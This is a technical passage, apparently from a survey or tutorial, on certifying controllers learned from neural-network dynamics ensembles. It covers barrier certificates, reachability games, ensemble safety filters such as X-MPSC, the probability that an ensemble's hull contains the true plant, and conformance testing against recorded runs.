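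If a verifier established the condition at every state, it would prove the switching claim for all time, but it would prove the hull claim only if the region were convex or h had enough margin. The check would be demanding because each member has four hidden layers of 400 units, whereas the plant networks that Wu and colleagues verified had at most 16 units per layer.

*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) gives a formal method for the step that CRABS does by sampling. Its algorithm computes a region where a trained network is provably a barrier function. It first uses reachability tools to find states from which the barrier value cannot get worse along a trajectory, then finds the part of the candidate region that lies within those states. For an ensemble, an engineer could run the first stage for every member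 and keep only the states that pass for all of them.

### A game against three standard deviations

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, allow errors larger than the differences between members. They work in continuous time with plants of the form

dx/dt = f₁(x) + f₂(x)u

For a pendulum, f₁ contains gravity and friction, and f₂ is the effect of the motor. Each of five networks learns both parts, and the averages of their predictions form the nominal model. An adversary may then shift every entry of f₁ and f₂ by up to three standard deviations of the five predictions at the current state.

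The result is a game. The controller tries to maximise the smallest distance to the unsafe states over the time horizon, and the opponent tries to minimise it. Let V(x, t) be that distance when both play optimally from state x at time t. If V(x, 0) is positive, x belongs to the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from the theory of such games, computes V from an equation that contains

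max over u, min over d₁ and d₂, of ∇V · (f₁ + d₁ + (f₂ + d₂)u)

where f₁ and f₂ are now the averages and d₁ and d₂ the opponent's shifts. The opponent always goes to an end of its interval, whichever one lowers the expression.

Suppose that at some state a higher angular velocity is safer, torque is limited to 2 in either direction, and the average motor effect is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The opponent reduces the effect to 0.7, so full torque still contributes 1.4. If the standard deviation is instead 0.4, the effect could range from −0.2 to 2.2. Full torque could then contribute −0.4, so the controller does better with the motor off.

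A simpler calculation treats the motor's uncertainty as a fixed disturbance of up to 2.4, whatever the torque. It gives −0.4 in the second case because it subtracts the full disturbance even when the motor is off. Wang and colleagues used this calculation as a baseline and found that it recovered a smaller safe set.

Solving the game gives the safest possible controller for the uncertain model. To verify an existing neural controller instead, an engineer would replace the maximum over u with the controller's output π(x) and keep the opponent's minimum. The resulting safe set is the same or smaller.

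### The pendulum and the TurtleBot

For the pendulum, Wang and colleagues trained five networks on 300 samples and computed the states from which the pole could stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. They knew the true equations, so they could compare the results with the true safe set. The set from the game lay entirely inside the true set, but using the averaged network alone certified some states from which the real pendulum fails.

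Another baseline replaced the three standard deviations with a bound from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to achieve a stated coverage. With 5,000 held-out samples and 95% coverage, the safe set was empty. This bound was the same at every state, so large errors in some parts of the state space widened it everywhere, while the ensemble's bound widened only where the networks disagreed. With other amounts of training data, the game also recovered more of the true safe set than this baseline.

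The comparison supports using bounds that vary with the state, but it does not show that an ensemble's spread is more trustworthy than conformal prediction. Coverage was measured for the conformal bound but not for the three-standard-deviation bound, which could be judged only because the true pendulum was known.

The hardware test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, carrying a payload at constant forward speed inside a rectangular area. The model's four state variables were the two position coordinates, heading and turning speed. Wang and colleagues recorded 120 trajectories of about five seconds each under random steering. The controller based on the averaged network drove the robot out of the area from both of its starting states. The controller from the game kept the robot inside from two nearby starting states.

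In another comparison, the robot drove straight ahead until a safety controller took over near the edge. The robot left the area when that controller was derived from a standard textbook model, but stayed inside when it was derived from the game. The method thus succeeded in all three of its runs. Even if the starts were drawn at random, three successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

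By Lemma 1, the computed set is truly safe if, at every state, the real errors in f₁ and f₂ both lie within the opponent's limits. Neither 95% coverage nor agreement between the networks meets this condition. The condition is also awkward to test, because a recorded transition reveals only the combined error in f₁ + f₂u. To separate the two errors, the engineer needs transitions from nearly the same state with different torques.

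The method also scales poorly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Standard solvers store V on a grid of states. With 100 values per coordinate, the grid has 10,000 points for the pendulum, 100 million for the TurtleBot and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12 state variables.

### Why the limits contain every member

In an ensemble of ten members or fewer, even an outlying member cannot fall outside the game's limits, which are calculated from a standard deviation.

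Take one coordinate and let e_i be the difference between member i's prediction and the average. These differences add up to zero. If member k is off by e_k, the other M − 1 differences must therefore add up to −e_k. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

Mσ² ≥ e_k² + (M − 1) · (e_k/(M − 1))² = e_k² · M/(M − 1)

and so

|e_k| ≤ √(M − 1) · σ

In an ensemble of five, no member's prediction can be more than two standard deviations (σ) from the ensemble average, and in an ensemble of ten, none can be more than three. For example, if four members predict an angular velocity of −0.70 and the fifth predicts −0.80, the average is −0.72 and σ is 0.04, so the fifth is two standard deviations away. Some software computes σ by dividing by M − 1 instead of the number of members, M, but ten is still the largest ensemble in which no member can be more than three standard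 deviations away. In an ensemble of 20, a lone outlier can be more than four standard deviations away.

The game's limits include the f₁ and f₂ of all five networks. At any state and torque, they also allow every velocity in the box around the five predictions, including every blend of them. A proof from the game implies the continuous-time versions of all five claims, with some margin. For five members, the ±3σ interval is always at least 1.9 times as wide as the members' range.

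The margin does not protect against errors that all members share. The five predictions, which range from −0.74 to −0.70, give limits of −0.76 and −0.68, so the real value of −0.60 falls outside them.

### X-MPSC: one tube per member

Gronauer and colleagues avoid the M^K sequences another way, by never switching members within a plan. Their 2024 method, X-MPSC (ensemble model predictive safety certification), checks actions while the system runs. When a learning agent proposes an action, X-MPSC searches for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The same plan is applied to all five members, and it must keep every member's tube within the constraints. Each tube must also end in a terminal set, from which a simple backup controller should be able to keep the system safe.

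The centre line of each tube follows one network's predicted means. At every step, the method stretches or shrinks the ellipsoid around it according to

F = A + BK

and then adds the newly predicted uncertainty. A and B describe how the predicted state responds to small changes in the state and the action, and K is a feedback rule that steers back towards the plan. With one coordinate, F = 0.8 and a new uncertainty of 0.03 per step, the half-width grows from 0.03 to 0.054 and then to 0.073.

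These tubes are approximations. The calculation treats each network as linear near the centre line and does not bound the resulting error, so even a plant identical to one member could leave that member's tube. As the formulas stand, each new ellipsoid also extends only one predicted standard deviation, which contains about 39% of outcomes for Gaussian noise in two coordinates.

Gronauer and colleagues link the tubes to the real system through Assumption 4.4, which requires the real system's trajectory to stay inside the tubes or their convex hull. The real state may lie in a different member's ellipsoid at each step. But a plant that mixes the members can leave this hull, so X-MPSC checks the claim about individual members, approximately and for a few steps ahead.

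The tests of X-MPSC used a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link arm and a drone, which have 2, 4, 8 and 12 state variables. The initial data were 8,000 samples from a safe but poorly performing controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second. X-MPSC had significantly fewer violations than the other methods overall, although one of them did about as well on the drone.

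Larger ensembles had fewer violations on average across 54 configurations of the pendulum task, with one, three or five members and five repeats each. Adding a physics model to each network helped more. Even when its parameters were off by 20%, the physics model cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone.

When the solver finds no plan that satisfies the constraints for all five members, X-MPSC continues with the previous plan. After several failures in a row, it turns the constraints into penalties, which allows it to violate them. The solver failed in this way in 0% to 2% of time steps in most tasks, but in about 39% in the worst case for the two-link arm.

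Computation time limits the method to small networks. On the pendulum, Gronauer and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per action with one member, 0.87 with five and 1.9 with ten. Widening each hidden layer from 20 to 100 units raised the time from 0.6 to 26 seconds, and planning 12 steps ahead instead of 5 raised it from 0.7 to 15. They therefore used at most 20 units per hidden layer. At 50 samples per second, a controller has 0.02 seconds to choose each action, so the tested version was far too slow for a real drone.

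### How one bad member restricts the controller

A plan must be safe under every member's predictions, so a single inaccurate member can rule out actions that are safe on the real plant. For example, the cart from the separate runs might now be at x = 1.8, and the plan might have to bring it back to within 1 of its mark. One member predicts x′ = x + 0.5u, and another, which models a much stronger motor, predicts x′ = x + 2.2u.

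Under the first member, the action must be between −5.6 and −1.6. Under the second, it must be between −1.27 and −0.36, because a stronger push would carry the cart too far to the other side. No single action satisfies both, and a longer plan does not help, since both members receive the same actions and only the sum of the actions matters. The method therefore finds no plan, even if the real motor matches the first member and the cart could return easily.

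Larger ensembles make this more likely. If each seed has a 5% chance of producing such an outlier at an important state, an ensemble of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and an ensemble of ten has a 40% chance. Gronauer and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which more members make the certification safer but also more conservative.

The other two methods are conservative for the same reason. In CRABS, an outlier can set the lowest value of h. In the game, it increases σ, which gives the opponent more freedom. As with a failed separate run, the best remedy is usually to collect a few new recordings near the state where the members disagree.

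### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Two later methods use disagreement to mark states the system should avoid, instead of planning for the worst member. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, call the reachable sets of X-MPSC heuristic and propose a replacement, UPSi. It combines the members into one prediction and one tube, and it allows a plan only where the members are sufficiently certain. Its measure of certainty is, in each coordinate,

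noise variance / (noise variance + variance between members)

averaged over the coordinates. With a noise variance of 0.0009 and a variance of 0.0002 between members, the certainty is 82%. If the noise variance were only 0.00001, the same disagreement would give 5%. For a nearly noise-free plant, the engineer would therefore have to choose the threshold with care.

UPSi also widens the tube by a bound on the linearisation error, which X-MPSC lacks. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. The theorem assumes that the noise is bounded and not underestimated, that certain smoothness constants are known, and that the combined prediction has negligible bias wherever the members are certain. The last assumption fails if all members share an error.

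In a cart-pole test with known constants, 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the tube. In exploration tests on the pendulum, the cart-pole and the drone, UPSi had fewer violations than X-MPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. But Frauenknecht and colleagues left out the linearisation bound and the feedback rule for the exploration tests, and state that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

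In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add states with high ensemble disagreement to the unsafe set. Their method, UNISafe, then uses reachability to steer away from both these states and known failures. They tested it in simulation and on a camera-guided robot arm, including on the game Jenga. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold so that most familiar transitions fall below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound how often unfamiliar transitions also fall below the threshold.

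An engineer can combine this idea with a worst-case proof by declaring states unsafe where the members' predictions differ widely, and then checking the box claim. The proof covers only regions where the members nearly agree, and the merged boxes stay small. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses measured prediction errors to adapt a safety filter while the robot runs. The adaptation improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it is reactive and gives no formal guarantee.

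Other work addresses the number of state variables. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) learn the reachability result for a vehicle with eight state variables and test it on a full-scale vehicle near its handling limit. Their method takes the size of the disturbance as an input, though it does not use an ensemble. If a certificate for an ensemble also took this input, an engineer could try limits other than three standard deviations without repeating the whole calculation.

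*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) notes that certifying neural dynamics after training scales poorly, and proposes networks that have a robust safe region by construction. Such networks would need careful testing as ensemble members, because the real plant may not have the safe region built into the architecture.

The largest formal proofs so far require the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any coordinate of the state never lowers any coordinate of the next state. In a traffic network, for example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. The method also requires that raising a coordinate never makes an unsafe state safe.

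For a monotone ensemble of this kind, the worst combination would be easy to find. The engineer starts every coordinate at its highest allowed value and, at each step, takes the highest of the members' predictions for each coordinate. No plant that stays within the members' range can exceed this trajectory, and the trajectory follows the box rule, so checking it determines exactly whether the box claim holds, using M × K predictions. A pendulum near upright is monotone while the motor is off, because it falls faster the further it leans. A controller that balances it has to reverse that effect, so the closed loop is not monotone and the engineer has to use boxes, tubes or certificates instead.

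## Testing whether the real plant lies inside the ensemble's hull

A proof of the hull or box claim covers the real plant only if the plant's next state always falls within the range the members' predictions span. Five networks can fail to enclose that state because of geometry alone, however well they were trained, so it helps to know what to expect from the geometry before checking the ensemble against recordings of the real plant.

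### How often a few members surround the truth

The hull of M points has at most M − 1 dimensions. Two points give a segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. If a drone's state has 12 coordinates, the hull of five predictions has no volume in that 12-dimensional space. It would need at least 13 predictions to have any.

Even a hull with volume may miss the truth. Wendel's theorem gives the probability, and Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state its conditions exactly. Call a member's prediction minus the real next state its error. Flipping the sign of any member's error must leave the joint distribution of the errors unchanged, and no d of the errors may be linearly dependent, where d is the number of coordinates. The hull of M members then contains the truth with probability

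1 − [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, d−1)] / 2^(M−1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

The formula comes from counting sign patterns. In the plane, the hull excludes the truth exactly when all the errors point to the same side of some line through the truth. There are 32 equally likely ways to flip the signs of five errors. The five lines through the truth, each perpendicular to one error, cut the plane into ten sectors, and each sector corresponds to one sign pattern that puts all the errors on the same side. The hull therefore excludes the truth in 10 of the 32 patterns and contains it in the other 22, or 69%.

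The one-step box does better. Judd, Smith and Weisheimer (2007), in *How good is an ensemble at capturing truth?*, proposed it for weather forecasts, whose models have far too many variables for the hull to be any use. If the errors are independent across coordinates and equally likely to be positive or negative, the box contains the truth with probability (1 − 1/2^(M−1))^d. For five members:

| Coordinates | Truth in the hull | Truth in the box |
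| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% |
| 3 | 31% | 82% |
| 4 | 6% | 77% |
| 5 | 0% | 72% |
| 12 | 0% | 46% |

With d coordinates, the hull needs 2d members for an even chance of containing the real plant, which is four for the pendulum and 24 for the drone. For a 95% chance with the drone's 12 coordinates, the hull needs 34 members and the box needs nine.

The hull percentages are also upper bounds. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) extends a result by Wagner and Welzl to show that, under a mild condition, the hull of independent draws from any distribution contains a given point with at most the probability in Wendel's formula. Better training can make the errors smaller, but as long as the seeds are independent, the hull of five members contains the truth in two coordinates at most 69% of the time.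 A proof about a whole run needs the hull to contain the truth at every state the plant visits. If ten widely separated states behaved independently, that would happen at all ten at most about 2% of the time.

These figures apply when the truth lies at the centre of the members' distribution. For an ideal posterior, the truth is one more draw from that distribution, which gave the earlier figure of one miss in three for a single coordinate. In *Absorption Probabilities for Gaussian Polytopes, and Regular Spherical Simplices*, Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017) derive a formula that extends this to several coordinates. With Gaussian draws in two coordinates, the truth falls outside the hull about 75% of the time.

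Only coordinates in which the members can differ count towards d. In the pendulum equations, the current angle and velocity determine the next angle, with no unknowns. If an engineer writes that equation in by hand, the members can differ only in velocity, and the probability of containment for centred errors rises from 69% to 94%. Containment then also requires the real angle to follow the hand-written equation exactly.

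### What a shared bias does

Jiménez and colleagues found that ensemble members trained on the same log tend to make the same mistakes, which the ensemble's spread does not show. The members' errors then have a preferred direction, so they lack the symmetry that Wendel's theorem requires.

Take one coordinate, and suppose that the members' predictions are Gaussian with standard deviation σ around a value 2σ above the truth. Each member is too high with probability 97.7%. All five are too high with probability 0.977⁵, or 89%, and the truth then lies outside their range. Judd and colleagues give the general formula, from which these values follow:

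| Shared bias | Truth outside 5 members | Truth outside 20 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | below 0.01% |
| 1σ | 42% | 3% |
| 2σ | 89% | 63% |
| 3σ | 99% | 97% |

With a bias of 2σ, the engineer needs 31 members for an even chance that the hull encloses the real plant, and 131 for a 95% chance. Adding coordinates lowers the chance. If the members spread equally in two coordinates and the same 2σ bias acts in one direction, the real plant lies outside the hull of five members about 98% of the time and outside the hull of 20 about 82% of the time.

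Hayakawa and colleagues prove a general version that does not assume Gaussian errors. In their result, α is the smallest share of seeds that can fall on one side of a line or plane through the true value. The number of members needed for an even chance that the hull contains the true value lies between 0.5/α and (3d + 1)/α. If nearly every seed smooths over the same jump in friction, α is close to zero, and training more members is a waste of time. The five members in the earlier example predict velocities from −0.70 to −0.74 when the true value is −0.60, a bias of about eight standard deviations.

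No calculation on the ensemble alone can reveal α, because it depends on where the truth is. That takes recordings.

### Testing one transition at a time

1. Freeze the controller and the ensemble. Run the real plant under that controller, from starting states drawn at random from the allowed set, and keep the recordings out of all training.
2. For each recorded transition, give the state and action to every member.
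3. Find the weighted average of the members' predictions that comes closest to the recorded next state.
4. Compare the remaining distance, the residual, with the error that the sensors could have caused.
5. Store the residual with its direction and with the state and action at which it occurred.

The third step is a small linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that standard software solves exactly. Let p_ij be member i's prediction of coordinate j and x′_j the recorded value. The program minimises r subject to

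|x′_j − (λ_1p_1j + … + λ_Mp_Mj)| ≤ r · s_j for every coordinate j

with nonnegative weights λ that add up to 1. The scales s_j make different units comparable. If the smallest r is zero, the recorded state lies in the hull.

Suppose three pendulum models predict the angle and velocity (0.21, −0.70), (0.21, −0.74) and (0.22, −0.72), and the sensors record (0.215, −0.736). Each coordinate is within the members' range, so the box contains the recorded state. With both scales set to 1, the linear program returns weights of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, which give the point (0.213, −0.734). The state therefore lies outside the hull, with a residual of 0.002.

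If the members differ in at least as many coordinates as there are members, the hull has no volume, so the test will almost always find that the real plant is outside it. The engineer should then test the box, which needs no optimisation. The box depends on the choice of coordinates, as Judd and colleagues note, so the test must use the same coordinates as the proof.

### Allowing for sensor noise

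A residual of 0.002 may be due to measurement error alone. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.001 radians and the software estimates velocity from two readings 0.1 seconds apart, the velocity can be off by 0.02, half the width of the members' range in the example. Errors in the recorded current state also affect the residual, because they give the members the wrong input.

Let e be the largest error that all of this can cause in the residual. The true residual then lies within e of the calculated residual r. If the engineer wants to show that the plant stays within a margin m of the hull, a transition clearly passes when r + e ≤ m and fails when r − e > m. Anything in between is undecided, and a cautious count treats it as a miss. Alternatively, the engineer can make the whole claim about measured values, as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) do in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty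 Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, where the guarantees obtained from noisy measurements apply to the measured quantities instead of the true states.

In their pendulum example, if the model allows for errors in the torque and the sensor but none in the hand-written angle equation, no amount of torque error can explain a recorded pair of states that violates that equation. Their linear program then has no solution, which indicates that the model needs another source of uncertainty. Control engineers call this kind of result model invalidation, meaning that no behaviour the model allows could have produced the data. A single clear miss refutes the hull claim in this sense, although the claim can't be proved by any number of passes.

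The pattern of misses is often more useful than their number. Residuals that are large only near ω = 0 suggest static friction, and residuals that grow over an hour of operation suggest a warming motor. Contact is worth analyzing separately because the pole obeys different equations while it touches a mechanical stop. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) splits each recorded run into sections by contact mode before fitting the uncertainty, and an engineer can sort residuals the same way.

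### From single steps to whole runs

If 300 independent transitions contain no misses, the miss rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for members that pass verification. At a rate of 1%, a 50-step run contains half a miss on average. The share of runs with a miss is then 50% if no run contains more than one, but only 1% if every affected run misses at every step. The test of single steps cannot distinguish these cases, so the guarantee has to allow for a miss in up to 50% of runs.

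To bring the share of affected runs down to 5% this way, the engineer needs a miss rate below 0.1%, and showing that takes 2,995 independent transitions without a miss. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) point out in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* that independent transitions have to come from independent trajectories, so a tester may have to discard large parts of each recording. To meet this requirement strictly, the engineer would run the pendulum 2,995 times and use one transition from each run.

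It is much better to check all 50 steps and score each run as a whole. If 59 independent runs contain no miss, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of runs contain one. With 300 runs, the bound is 1%. For a property without a time limit, neither approach is enough. Coppola and colleagues note that if each step may fail with some fixed probability, the guaranteed probability of never failing drops to zero as the horizon grows.

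The engineer can also measure the size of the misses instead of counting them. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, take N independent pairs of state and action, measure how far the real robot ends up from the model's prediction, and keep the largest distance. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new pair exceeds that distance with probability at most ε. The same formula works for whole runs if the engineer records the largest distance in each run. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs will not exceed the largest of 59 such values at any step. The engineer can later use this number as a margin when repairing the proof.

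Akella and colleagues used their bound to design controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, with a simple vehicle model for both. The controllers met their objectives in randomised hardware tests without further tuning. In simulation, however, they drew a new random disturbance within the bound at every step. As with the drifting cart, this rarely reproduces an error that persists for a whole run, but a worst-case proof with the same bound would cover such an error.

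### Comparing runs with the reachable sets

A K-step proof computes a set of possible states for each step and shows that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. A run that stays inside the sets is therefore safe, even if the plant left the ensemble's hull at some step. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable sets contain everything the real system can do at each step. Checking whether recorded runs stay inside those sets is one form of conformance testing.

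Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff compare this with two stricter conditions. Trace conformance requires a single model trajectory that matches the whole recorded output. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce every recorded transition from the recorded state. The hull test checks simulation conformance. If a run passes at every step, the whole run is a trajectory that the hull rule allows, because its transitions chain together.

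A recording can stay within the model's reachable sets even if no trajectory of the model produces it. For example, suppose a model describes a pendulum that hangs at rest until one push moves it by a to the left or right, where it stays for the next step. The possible positions are −a and a at both steps, so a recording of a followed by −a stays within the reachable sets. No trajectory of the model produces this recording, because the pendulum doesn't move between the two steps.

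The difference is large in practice. Lützow and colleagues simulated a pendulum 5% longer than the model assumed and fitted the model's uncertainty to 200 runs, using each condition in turn. They then measured, for each condition separately, the share of new runs that met it:

| Condition used for fitting | Within the reachable sets | Whole output reproduced | Every transition reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
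| Reachable sets | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole output | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Every transition | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model in the first row reproduces none of the new runs exactly, but it is good enough for a safety proof. Reproducing every transition made the reachable sets less precise. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, they had to be about 1.7 times as wide per output coordinate. An ensemble that fails the hull test may therefore still support a K-step proof, because the overestimate in the reachable sets can cover small misses.

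*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to the real system, but notes that samples cannot prove conformance in general, only check it. The paper also requires that the software computing the sets for the proof be the same as the software used in the conformance test, or overestimate the sets more. If the engineer later uses tighter bounds to prove a stronger claim, the old test results no longer apply and the recordings must be tested again.

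Reachable sets computed from a large starting box are wide, so the test may miss a plant that behaves quite unlike the ensemble members. A more sensitive test recomputes the sets from each run's own measured start, widened only by the sensor error. These sets are much smaller, and a run that stays inside them also stays inside the sets for the full starting box, provided those sets are valid and are computed by the same rule with bounds at least as loose.

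Counting the safe runs among the 59 runs of the real plant gives the same 5% bound on failures as conformance testing, without an ensemble or a proof. Conformance testing is still useful because it can expose a faulty model before anything breaks. For example, if a pendulum leaves its reachable set at step 20 but never leans beyond 0.5 radians, the run is safe but shows that the proof's assumption is false. The same recordings can also support a proof for a different set of unsafe states, as long as the controller and the starting distribution stay the same.

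Engineers can deliberately search for disagreement between the plant and the ensemble. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines conformance as how close the outputs of a model and its implementation are, and uses existing search tools to look for behaviour where they differ too much. For an ensemble, the search could favour starting states from which the members' predictions disagree. Such tests are good for finding runs where the plant leaves the hull, but their results can't count toward the statistical bound, which requires randomly drawn runs.

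### How the test can mislead

The easiest way to get a false pass is to test on recordings from another controller. The training log often comes from a gentle controller that keeps the pole near upright. Held-out transitions from that log may all fall inside the hull, while the controller under test swings the pole faster and applies larger torques, in a range where the ensemble members are wrong. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff make the general point that a bound applies to the distribution that produced the test runs. Runs designed to excite the system particularly well therefore give a bound that is valid for that design but not for normal operation.

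When steps within a run are correlated, counting transitions overstates the amount of evidence. Six runs of 50 steps contain 300 transitions, but if the same fault affects a whole run, they provide only six independent samples. Even if none of the six runs contains a miss, the true share of runs with a miss could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

Random starts can also miss regions that the proof covers. Suppose the pendulum starts with |θ| and |ω| both at most 0.1, and the members are wrong only for starts in a square of side 0.02 in one corner. The square is 1% of the starting box, so 300 random starts would all miss it about 5% of the time. The proof covers every start in the box, while the test bounds only an average over starts. If the corners matter most for safety, the engineer should test them separately. The most dangerous states may never be tested, because few people will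 drive a real machine towards its limits to check a model.

Adjusting the ensemble to the test data weakens the result as well. If the engineer adds the misses to the training log and retrains, the new ensemble needs new test runs. Widening the uncertainty to fit the recordings is legitimate, but each fitted number increases the number of test runs needed. A 5% bound at 95% confidence takes 59 runs with one fitted number and 181 with five, by the formula that Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use.

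A study of a real brake test bench shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recorded eight braking runs with different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They fitted the uncertainty to six of the runs, and the resulting sets also enclosed the other two. Their guarantee for the expected share of new runs inside the sets is

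1 − (number of fitted values) / (number of runs + 1)

so six fitted values and six runs would guarantee only 14%. They say themselves that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, with varied inputs, since all eight used the same pressure command.

The plant can also change after the test. If a bearing wears or a technician replaces the motor, the earlier runs no longer represent the machine. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend immediately widening the uncertainty by engineering judgement, and state that no statistical guarantee holds until there are enough new recordings. Slower changes can distort the test itself. If all 59 runs take place on one afternoon with a warm motor, the bound applies only to a warm motor, not to the first run on a cold morning.

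## What can be guaranteed when the real plant lies outside the hull

If nothing bounds the distance between the real next state and the hull, a proof about the ensemble implies nothing about the real plant. Suppose the pendulum's motor can deliver a torque of at most 2, and the engineer has proved the controller safe on every plant in the hull when the pole starts at rest at θ = 0.15. In the pendulum equations, gravity accelerates the pole outwards at 1.46 and full torque pulls it back at 2, so the pole recovers. Then someone attaches a payload to the tip, doubling the mass. Gravity still accelerates the pole at 1.46, but full torque pulls it back at only 1, so the pole falls whatever the controller does.

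The members' predictions don't reveal the error, because the log was recorded before the payload was added. The error is also small in a single step, after which the real velocity differs from the predicted one by 0.1. Contact causes the same problem. If the pole touches a cable at 0.25 radians and the log contains no angles above 0.2, every member predicts free motion through the cable.

No finite log can rule out a plant that moves as recorded from every logged state but jumps to an unsafe state from one the log missed. Ruling it out takes an assumption about the plant, usually a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, state that without such prior knowledge, strong safety guarantees over many steps are generally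 infeasible. They instead certify one step at a time, guaranteeing with a stated confidence that most safe states lead to another safe state with at least a stated probability.

A bound of ε on the residual at every state the closed loop can visit is enough to repair both kinds of proof.

### Margin in a barrier certificate

Let C be a Lipschitz constant of the barrier function h, so that h differs between two states by at most C times their distance. The real next state x′ lies within ε of some point y in the hull, and therefore

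h(x′) ≥ h(y) − Cε

The certificate is valid for the real plant if, from every state with h ≥ 0, h is at least Cε at every point of the hull. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the required margin is 0.02. If the verifier checked only the members' predictions, the engineer adds the allowance for blends to this margin. That allowance was 0.004 in the earlier pendulum example. The other two conditions do not involve the plant, so they do not change.

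The repaired guarantee still has no time limit. Errors do not accumulate from step to step, because each step starts from a state with h ≥ 0.

Some valid certificates have no margin. The vehicle that steers to the right of a post follows q′ = 2q + 0.2 under one ensemble member and q′ = 2q + 0.8 under the other, and h = q − 0.2p is a common certificate. From the starting state, the first member moves to q = 0.2 and p = 1, where h = 0. If the real vehicle ends up a millimetre further left, it is outside the certified region.

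With the same controller and members, h = q − 0.1p gives a much better result. This function is also zero at the start and negative wherever the vehicle would hit the post. From any state on the way with h ≥ 0, both members lead to a state where h is at least 0.1. If only the sideways position can be wrong, C is 1, so the vehicle misses the post even with an error of 10 centimetres at every step. It is therefore worth searching for the certificate with the largest margin instead of stopping at the first valid one.

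*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea for stability in continuous time. The Lyapunov function must fall faster than β under the learned model, where β exceeds the function's steepest slope times the largest model error. For a simulated path-following unicycle, the steepest slope was 4.43 and the error bound works out to 0.0223. Their product is 0.099, just below the verified β of 0.1.

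### How far a run can drift from the model

A K-step proof has no certificate to reset the error at each step, so the errors accumulate. Suppose that one step of any member's closed loop multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L (no relation to the length of the pole). Let x be the real state, and let y be a model state that started in the same place. At each step, some weighted average of the members' predictions from x comes within ε of the real next state. Move y with the same weights. Then

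distance after the step ≤ L · (distance before the step) + ε

The distance starts at zero, so after K steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)) = ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1)

or Kε if L = 1. For ε = 0.01:

| L | Drift after 20 steps | Drift after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

If L is below 1, the drift never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first row.

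The K-step proof holds for the real plant if each reachable set stays further from the unsafe states than the drift at that step. Suppose the pendulum never leans beyond 1.2 radians in any reachable set, which leaves a margin of 0.3 radians. That margin covers the drift for 30 steps if L = 1, but only 14 if L = 1.1.

The unfavourable case is common. The pendulum's next angle is θ + 0.1ω whatever the torque, so two states that differ by 0.01 in both coordinates can differ by 0.011 in angle one step later. If the engineer measures distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences, L is at least 1.1 for every controller. A distance that weighs angle and velocity together, such as the square root of a quadratic Lyapunov function, can bring L below 1 near upright if the loop is stable there, but the engineer then has to measure ε with that distance too.

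The drift bound extends the hull claim but not the member claim, because the comparison trajectory y may use different weights at every step. In the two-matrix example, a plant that alternates between the members has zero residual at every step but becomes unsafe, even though neither member does on its own. To extend the member claim, ε must bound the plant's distance from one fixed member's prediction throughout the run. For the switching claim, ε must bound the distance from the nearest member's prediction at each step, and for the average claim, the distance from the average prediction.

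The bound also holds for the box claim if L and ε are defined using the largest coordinate difference. With Euclidean distance, the inequality could fail because the weights in the box claim differ between coordinates.

### Rerunning the proof with a larger hull

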